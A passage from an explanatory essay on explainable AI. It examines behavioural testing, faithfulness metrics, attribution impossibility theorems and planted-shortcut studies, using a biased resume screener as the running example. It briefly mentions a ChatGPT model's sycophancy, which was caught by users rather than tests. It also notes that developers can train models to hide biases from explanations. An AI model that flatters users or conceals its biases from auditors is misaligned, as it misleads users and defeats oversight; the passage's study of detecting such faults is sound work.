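Another response to poor metrics is to write better tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method that organises behavioural tests in a grid. The rows are abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive. Templates are used to generate hundreds of cases from each test idea.

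The CheckList paper provides some of the best evidence that a high score can conceal a basic failure. It tested two classifiers, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, whose accuracy on a standard set of film reviews was 92.7% and 94.8%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the first failed 84.8% of the time and the second 7.2%, a difference that their similar accuracy scores did not reveal. The switch from films to airlines may account for some of the failures, and current models are far better, but a high score can still conceal a failure in a newer model. CheckList also helped a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model find new bugs, even though the team had already tested the model extensively.

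When someone suspects a specific problem, a behavioural test is usually a better tool than attribution. It needs no theory of what an attribution means, it covers thousands of cases, and it requires only an interface to the model. This is why auditors of hiring models swap the names on resumes.

Someone has to suspect a problem before they can test for it. Ribeiro and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point and not exhaustive, so the incompleteness argument applies here too. OpenAI had a large set of tests but none for sycophancy. Explanations can help by suggesting what to test, since a reviewer may see a large negative score on a word she would never have thought to examine. But they only reduce the problem. If 3% of applications mention a women's organisation, a reviewer who reads explanations for 50 random applications has about a one-in-five chance of seeing none that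 do. At OpenAI, people raised the alarm after talking to the model at length, not after reading an explanation.

This reply holds for text, and more strongly for generators than for classifiers, because a generator has far more possible inputs and outputs than any grid could cover. It supports using explanations to propose faults and tests to confirm them, but not using explanations instead of tests.

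### Does the programme rest on false assumptions?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make the broadest attack. They argue that a decade of work on explaining black boxes to users rests on five assumptions that the evidence contradicts:

- that explaining a model's algorithm is always necessary or helpful for trust;
- that AI systems reason in much the same way as people;
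- that computation from data is central to how both people and machines form knowledge;
- that an AI system can form reliable knowledge without continuing correction from experts;
- that explanations lead users to trust a model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

They also raise a logical objection to explanations, most of which, they say, come from a second, simpler model. If the second model matches the first completely, the first was already readable and the explanation was unnecessary. If it does not, a third model must explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

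The regress argument is not convincing, because a reviewer who doubts an approximation can query the original model and compare the two answers, without needing another model to explain the approximation. Deletion scores and counterfactual edits involve no second model, unless a model writes the edits.

The case for explanations as a tool for developers and auditors doesn't depend on any of the five assumptions. A reviewer can object when "women's" lowers a score without supposing that the screener thinks like a recruiter. Afroogh and colleagues limit their main criticism to explanations meant to secure end users' trust, and they grant that the same techniques help developers with debugging. The criticism is serious when explanations are meant to help people decide when to trust an output, because the first and last assumptions bear directly on whether they do.

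In one study of a BERT model that assigned brain scans to imaging protocols, integrated gradients highlighted words whose removal sharply reduced the model's performance, but experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms. Afroogh and colleagues treat this mostly as a failure of the explanation. The explanation could equally be correct, if the model really was relying on generic words. They acknowledge that one cannot easily tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault, which is also a problem when explanations are used for debugging.

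One proposed alternative to explanation is verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs and certify it, and users rely on the certificate. Its proponents compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors prescribe on the evidence of clinical trials although nobody fully understands how it works. Verification is a sound approach for translation, since a bilingual expert can tell whether a sentence is right without knowing why the system produced it. But unlike a drug, a language model can change after it has been tested. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each of which could have invalidated a certificate. Job screening has a problem that is harder to fix, because an employer never observes how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Experts can judge whether a rejection looks reasonable, but no later outcome will show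 that it was a mistake, so much of what they can examine is the reasons for it.

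## How can we tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Experts who examine the reasons given for a rejection learn about the screener only if those reasons actually produced the rejection. This is hard to confirm because nobody has the true reasons to compare them with. Sun points out that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

Some obvious tests do not show whether an explanation is true to the model. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility. Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations does not work either, because an explanation can help them without reflecting the model's reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust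 the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve.

Early researchers also compared explanation methods with one another, reasoning that two methods were unlikely to agree unless both were faithful. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) explains that this reasoning is circular, and that when two methods disagree, the comparison cannot show which is wrong. Researchers who plant a known shortcut in the training data know what a correct explanation should identify, but only for the altered model. Most researchers instead change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

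### Removing the important words, or keeping only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two standard measures. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews and factual claims, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Its measures of faithfulness do not depend on where those marks fall. If r is the set of words that an explanation singles out, and m is the model's probability for the label it originally chose, then

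comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model becomes less confident when the words the explanation marks as important are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that the model stays nearly as confident when given only those words.

The screener from the earlier example gave the chess captain a 0.41 chance of an interview, so its probability for "reject" was 0.59. Suppose the explanation singles out "women's". Without that word, the probability of "reject" falls to 0.38, so comprehensiveness is 0.59 − 0.38 = 0.21. To measure sufficiency, the tester submits only the word "women's". If the screener gives "reject" a probability of 0.55, sufficiency is 0.59 − 0.55 = 0.04. Both results support the explanation.

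For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They do the same with random scores, because removing words at random also lowers a model's confidence. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, they obtained these averages:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people's marks (higher is better) |
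|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both deletion tests, but apart from random scores it was the worst at matching what people had marked. A developer who chose a method because its highlights looked sensible would have chosen attention. On another of the datasets, where the task is to judge whether a source supports a claim, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME's was 0.212.

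LIME has an advantage here because both LIME and the test work by deleting words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched directly for the set of words with the best test result. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Optimising for the test is fine if it measures the right thing, but otherwise the winning explanation will score well because of the test's flaws.

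### The attention debate

Attention was the first popular explanation for language models to face this kind of scrutiny. In 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* found that attention weights correlated little with gradient scores or deletion scores. It also looked for different attention patterns that would yield similar decisions on the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this approach and trained whole models to mimic the original model's predictions with different attention. They also found that attention carries useful information in some cases.

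According to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the two sides relied on different assumptions. One was that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have similar reasons. The other was that two models which always make the same predictions must reason alike. Neither is strictly true, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful. Later results support this approach. Madsen and colleagues cite two studies that used different tests and both found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Evidence from a vendor that a method worked on film reviews is therefore little evidence that it explains a resume screener faithfully.

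### Deleted text is unlike real text

The sufficiency score of 0.04 for "women's" looks less impressive if the screener gives "reject" a probability of 0.57 when it receives only the word "club", because "club" would then have an even better score of 0.02. The likely cause is that the screener learned from complete resumes and rejects anything so short. Its response to one word is therefore weak evidence of how it used that word in a full application.

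Deletion tests face the out-of-distribution objection because they rely on inputs unlike those the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this objection to accuracy, which may fall after a deletion because the model has lost information or because the input no longer resembles the training data.

Hase and colleagues consider that version too weak. They reply that the cause is clear for any one trained model, since the tester removed some words and the output changed. They object instead that accidents of training can determine the output on strange text. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask token, the symbol for a blank. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which no training example taught it to classify.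 Retraining on the same data with another random seed could change that output and therefore every explanation. This is a problem because people who read an explanation expect to learn what the model picked up from data.

The result also depends on how the tester removes words. On one sentiment dataset, replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with mask tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended these zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients.

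One remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which a tester ranks the features of every example, removes the top-ranked share throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen damaged inputs in training, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. But as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges, when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. If the tester removes "women's" and leaves "Smith College", the new screener can learn the same bias from the college.

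Madsen and colleagues also point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the right answer, because the pattern of gaps may itself reveal the label. Above all, the tester measures a different model from the one in service. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the procedure has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is. ROAR can help researchers compare explanation methods, but an auditor needs to know what one particular screener relied on.

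A better remedy is to train the model to handle deletions before it is deployed. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each input to every training batch, with at least half of its words masked and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness that random search found fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. Much of the higher figure apparently came from the ordinary model's reaction to unfamiliar text. LIME scored below random search on the ordinary models and above it on the models trained with masking, though both gaps were about the size of the statistical error.

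Madsen and colleagues fine-tune models of the RoBERTa family in a similar way. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. Before they trust a deletion test, they check statistically whether the masked texts still resemble what the model was trained on. This check can detect a problem but cannot rule one out. They then mask the highest-scoring words a few at a time and recompute the scores after each step, so that a redundant word can rise in the ranking once the word it duplicates is masked. An explanation passes only if masking these words harms the model's performance more than masking random words does. Across 16 datasets, explanation methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods.

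This is the most convincing fix for classifiers, but only the developer can make it. An auditor who receives a finished screener can ask for a version prepared in this way, and the results will then apply to that version. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this preparation in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in those ways. Gradient scores fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and people usually ask about larger ones. Deletion scores fail the second on any model that was not trained on inputs with deletions.

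### Do the methods work on large language models?

Most of the evidence above comes from small classifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested eight attribution methods and random scores on two text generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification tasks and two open-ended text tasks.

They started from a softer deletion test, which removes words by chance instead of removing the top words outright. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, it does the reverse, so high-scoring words are the most likely to be zeroed out. In this version, higher results are better on both measures.

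Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in the original test. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which improves its result whether or not it ranks the words well. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then beat all six established methods in that comparison on sufficiency. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

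(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, all eight methods beat random scores on average sufficiency, and no method was clearly best. The results for comprehensiveness were much worse. On one of the two models, the eight methods' averages ranged from 0.490 to 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. On the other, attention and two methods that alter the input did worse than random scores. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, had the best average on both models.

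These models are small by the standards of 2026, and zeroed embeddings are still unlike normal text. Even so, some well-known methods did no better than random scores, so anyone who relies on word scores for a large model should first check how much better they are than random scores on that model and task.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a method that builds a graph of influences instead of taking the scores for an answer directly. On 500 examples with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the graph did better than the direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. This is good evidence that the graph is an improvement, but comparing two methods does not establish how faithful either of them is.

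Explanations of generated text are also hard to test by deletion, because a model can often replace what the tester removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* deletes the source sentences that an explanation identifies, generates the text again and checks whether the new version still supports the original statement. Deletion had a limited effect for every method, because the model could produce plausible text from what it had memorised in training. For example, a biography may still give the right birthplace after the tester deletes the source sentence that states it, even if the original answer came from that sentence. Written justifications are harder still and need their own tests, because they may not point to any particular words that a tester could delete.

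### Two cues to the same fact

Even if these problems did not exist and the screener responded sensibly to every deletion, methods would still disagree because they measure different things. An application might contain two cues to the applicant's gender: the word "women's" and a degree from Smith College, a women's college. Using invented numbers, say the applicant's chance of an interview is 0.62 with neither cue, 0.41 with either one alone, and 0.40 with both.

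Deleting "women's" raises her chance from 0.40 to 0.41, so its deletion score is −0.01. "Smith College" has the same score. Deleting one cue at a time hides the penalty, as it did when "women's" appeared twice in one resume.

The Shapley value averages each cue's effect over the possible orders in which the cues can be added. Whichever cue comes first lowers the chance from 0.62 to 0.41, a change of −0.21. The second lowers it from 0.41 to 0.40, a change of −0.01. Each cue comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (−0.21 − 0.01) / 2 = −0.11. The two values add up to −0.22, the full penalty.

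Both calculations are correct. The deletion score measures the effect of removing one cue and leaving everything else alone, so the applicant can use it to see that editing out "women's" would gain her almost nothing. The Shapley value divides the total penalty between the two cues, which helps an auditor who wants to know whether there is a penalty at all. It would be a mistake for the applicant to read the Shapley value of −0.11 as what she would gain by deleting the word, or for the auditor to read the deletion score of −0.01 as the influence of gender.

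Correlated cues cause a further problem when the developer retrains the model. If most applicants who mention a women's organisation also attended a women's college, one training run may produce a screener that relies on the organisation, and the next may produce an equally accurate one that relies on the college. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between runs, because a fixed ranking would be wrong about at least one model. Declaring the features tied avoids this but leaves the ranking incomplete. An employer that retrains its screener therefore needs new explanations, even if accuracy has not changed.

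### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

When explanation methods disagree, practitioners often don test them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna and colleagues reported that practitioners tend to resolve such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Testing the methods and keeping the best one may not settle the matter either, because the tests also conflict.

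In the two-cue application, the screener's probability of "reject" is 0.60 with both cues, 0.59 with one and 0.38 with neither. If the rest of the resume stays in place, an explanation that names only "women's" fails on comprehensiveness, because removing that word lowers the probability by only 0.01. The same explanation does very well on sufficiency, because keeping "women's" and removing "Smith College" also lowers the probability by only 0.01. The results differ because either cue can produce the rejection without the other.

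Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts are possible between any two of three common criteria. Two of them are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, checks whether the scores predict the size of the model's response:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

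The predicted change is the sum of the scores of the deleted words, and a lower result is better. Even this one criterion can rank the two methods in opposite orders, depending on which words the tester deletes. If the tester deletes one cue at a time, the deletion scores predict the change exactly, while the Shapley values are off by 0.10. If the tester deletes both cues together, the Shapley values are exact, while the deletion scores predict a change of 0.02 instead of 0.22.

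Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and find that the criteria differ in how they interpret an explanation. Some require the explanation's scores to predict changes in the output, some require the output to change when the named words are removed, and others require it to stay the same when only those words remain.

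One of their examples reverses the two-cue case. A lender's model adds 4 points of risk (on the log-odds scale) only when a short credit history and high use of existing credit occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 for each half of the pair, so a notice that gives the applicant two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But fixing either half of the pair would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the reasons in the notice. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it. Deletion scores would have given each half the full 4 points, so the notice would have named both, although in the two-cue case deletion scores hid the penalty altogether.

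So an auditor has to decide what the explanation is for and choose a test that fits that purpose, rather than just ask for "the most faithful explanation." She should choose the test before she sees the results, because someone free to pick any test can make a poor explanation look good.

### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, that two common inferences from attribution scores are unsafe for a large class of methods. One is that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output. The other is that a score near zero means the feature does not matter.

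The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

There are also conditions on the model and its inputs. The feature must vary over a range around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the reviewer cares about. The class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

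Suppose a reviewer wants to use the scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near the input, such as whether more experience raises or lowers an applicant's chance. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities that she decides correctly when the first or the second hypothesis is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Under the conditions above,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

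A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based only on the scores can guarantee better.

For example, suppose a screener looks only at years of experience and gives an applicant a chance of 0.2 at zero years, the baseline, and 0.6 at ten. Completeness requires the score for experience to be 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. With one such screener, the chance might still be rising at ten years, while with another it might peak at 0.8 after eight years and be falling by ten. Experience gets +0.4 in both cases, but an eleventh year would help the applicant with the first screener and hurt her with the second. The score measures the change from zero years to ten, so it doesn't show whether one more year would help her.

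Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for features that vary continuously and say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two. But the two-cue example shows that Shapley values can mislead in the same way for words. Here are three possible screeners:

| Screener | Chance with neither cue | Chance with one cue | Chance with both cues | Shapley value of each cue |
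|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.11 |

An applicant with both cues who deletes "women's" gains 0.01 with screener A, gains 0.11 with screener B and loses 0.10 with screener C. The attributions are the same in all three cases.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on real models, although a developer can also train a model to hide a bias from explanations. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method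 did well on images. None of the experiments used text, so how often attributions mislead in this way for language models remains an open question.

The theorem leaves several things possible. All these methods describe a linear model correctly. A plain gradient reliably shows how the output responds to a sufficiently small change, although nobody can edit a resume by an infinitesimal amount. Most usefully, a reviewer can make the change she is interested in and query the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, then n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

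1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that is not there. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, the number rises to roughly 20,000.

Words are easier in one respect, because each is either present or absent. For the two cues, four queries give every number in a row of the table, so the reviewer can see the full penalty and the gain from each edit. With a long list of suspect words, she cannot try every combination, so she has to choose which ones to test.

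## Can explanations reveal wrong reasoning before a model is deployed?

Before a model is released, explanations might help a developer confirm a fault that someone already suspects, find one that nobody suspected, or certify that the model has no serious fault. The evidence is good for confirming, mixed for finding and very weak for certifying, but people often cite success at one of these as evidence for the others. A developer who suspects that her screener penalises the word "women's" can check with a few queries, but it is harder to know which words to suspect.

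### The experiments behind the claim

The claim that explanations catch wrong reasoning owes much to LIME, which scores words by deleting random groups of them. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task, is called a shortcut. The held-out posts came from the same discussion groups, so the shortcut worked on them too.

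Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject. It was 57.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. The first version had scored higher on the posts, so a developer who compared only those scores would have deployed the version that did worse on the web pages.

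The blog post *LIME* (2016) shows how to check such an explanation. Another classifier, trained on the same two groups, gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP", another header word, scores of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability by 0.26. When they were deleted, it fell to about 0.31, as expected.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether lay people could use the explanations. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Four groups of 100 people each used one of two explanation methods and saw posts chosen in one of two ways. People chose well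 in all four groups, but they did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better when the posts were chosen carefully instead of at random.

The choice of examples matters because nobody can read an explanation for every output. Ribeiro and colleagues first compute an importance for each word j across all the texts:

importance of word j = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's score in text i. They then pick texts one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 applications mention "women's", with a score of −0.2 each, and 3,000 mention "Python", with a score of 0.25 each. The importances are about 7.7 and 27.4. Once the reviewer has an application with "Python", further ones add nothing for that word, so an application with "women's" moves up the list. The price is that someone must first explain all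 10,000 applications, which takes ten million queries at 1,000 queries each.

In a second experiment, lay people repaired the worse classifier. Ten participants each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it once for each participant. Five new people then worked on each resulting classifier, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know that those pages existed. A round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. Participants also largely agreed on which words to remove. When the posts were carefully chosen, they removed about 200 words, 174 of which were each marked by at least half of the participants.

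In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, labelling a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

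These experiments are good evidence that people can recognise a bad reason when they see one, but weaker evidence that they will discover a fault in practice. The participants who compared classifiers knew they had to choose one. The students never rated a sound classifier, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in a sound one too. "Posting" and snow are also obviously irrelevant once highlighted, whereas few recruiters would have objected to "captured", a word that Amazon's tool favoured.

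### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

A reader can recognise a shortcut only if the explanation ranks it near the top. To find out which methods do this, Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut in a model and see which methods find it. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert invented tokens and set the labels as the shortcut dictates. Add these examples to the training data, and build a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
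3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Check that both do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model gets almost everything right on the planted test set and that the second does no better than chance. The first model must then be using the planted tokens.
5. Rank the words of each planted example with every explanation method.
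6. Compute precision, the share of the top k words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues planted three shortcuts: a single token, a token that counts only when a second token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. Real shortcuts can be just as simple. They cite findings that BERT classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10".

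In step 3, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test sets by an average of 0.6 points at most, so an ordinary test would reveal little about them.

The table gives precision over nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments labelled for toxicity). Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. For LIME and integrated gradients, the figures come from the settings that did best overall.

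| Method | BERT, average (range) | LSTM, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.00) | 0.61 (0.37 to 1.00) |
| LIME | 0.83 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.99) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.59) | 0.82 (0.35 to 1.00) |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. With the LSTM, its precision on two-token shortcuts was always close to 0.5, roughly the score for finding only one of the two tokens. In toxic-comment data where the shortcut needed a second token, a reader would have had to go 26 words down the LSTM's ranking, on average, to find both, compared with two words for BERT. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass layers.

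Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in each word's gradient instead of taking the norm lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings, which Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended for text, did no better on BERT than gradient times input.

A developer therefore cannot pick a method from a published ranking, but she can run the protocol on a copy of her own model, plant shortcuts like the ones she suspects, and use the method that finds them. This prepares her well to confirm a suspicion. It is less useful for judging whether the method would help her discover shortcuts she does not already suspect, because the planted tokens occur nowhere else in the data and any reader would notice them when highlighted, while a natural shortcut may be an ordinary word.

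### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave explanations to people who did not know what the model's fault was. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of each dataset. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class with the planted signal. It counted as sound if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

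They then compared explanations in three ways, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical:

- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and the sound model on images without the signal. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's explanations look normal.
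- False alarm compares the two models on images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound model's explanations look as suspicious as the faulty model's.

For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on known-signal detection, 0.35 to 0.75 on cause for concern and 0.51 to 0.68 on false alarm. The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not. None reliably showed when the model relied on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

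Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not reveal an unknown signal. Their cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. For three of the four methods, the score was below 0.4, which counts as weak similarity under their rule of thumb, so the faulty model's explanations did look different from a sound model's. But a developer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

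Their study of 200 people tests that situation more directly. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and the researchers told only one group about possible misleading signals. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
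|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale and not low enough to stop a release. Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been warned and saw concept scores. These scores measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user has defined, so someone has to think of the concept first.

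This is consistent with the husky experiment, because the students there saw photographs that contained the shortcut, along with two mistakes that pointed to it. Of the 27 students, 12 had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' advice for confirming a visible shortcut also involves using inputs that contain the suspected signal, and the developer then explains the output that the signal favours.

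Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image classifiers for each of three planted signals. They then trained another classifier, the detector, to judge from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty model. The detector learned from 70 models of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each. An accuracy of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

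The detector's overall accuracy ranged from 57% to 100% on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. On one set, it was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps from integrated gradients. It succeeded even on images from unrelated classes without the signal, where people could see nothing obviously wrong in the heatmaps.

The reply shows that the failure is partly due to the human reader. It does not give developers a way to find unknown faults, because the detector was trained on 140 models already labelled faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same signal as the test models. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already suspect that signal. To find unknown faults, a detector would have to recognise signals absent from its training data.

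### Faults that no single word carries

Word highlights cannot show some of the shortcuts that models learn from text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The model can learn to answer "yes" whenever the sentences share most of their words. Highlighting individual words cannot show this shortcut, because overlap is a relation between the two sentences.

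Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on an output, can do better here. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed using this technique from robust statistics to debug models and detect errors in datasets. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried it on a BERT model they trained on 10,000 sentence pairs.

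In one case the model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". A person would reach this answer by knowing how the passive voice works. The training pair that most supported the model's answer was the sentence "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. In the other influential pairs, the two sentences also shared many words. The model had probably relied on shared words rather than grammar, and an accuracy score could not have shown this because the answer was correct.

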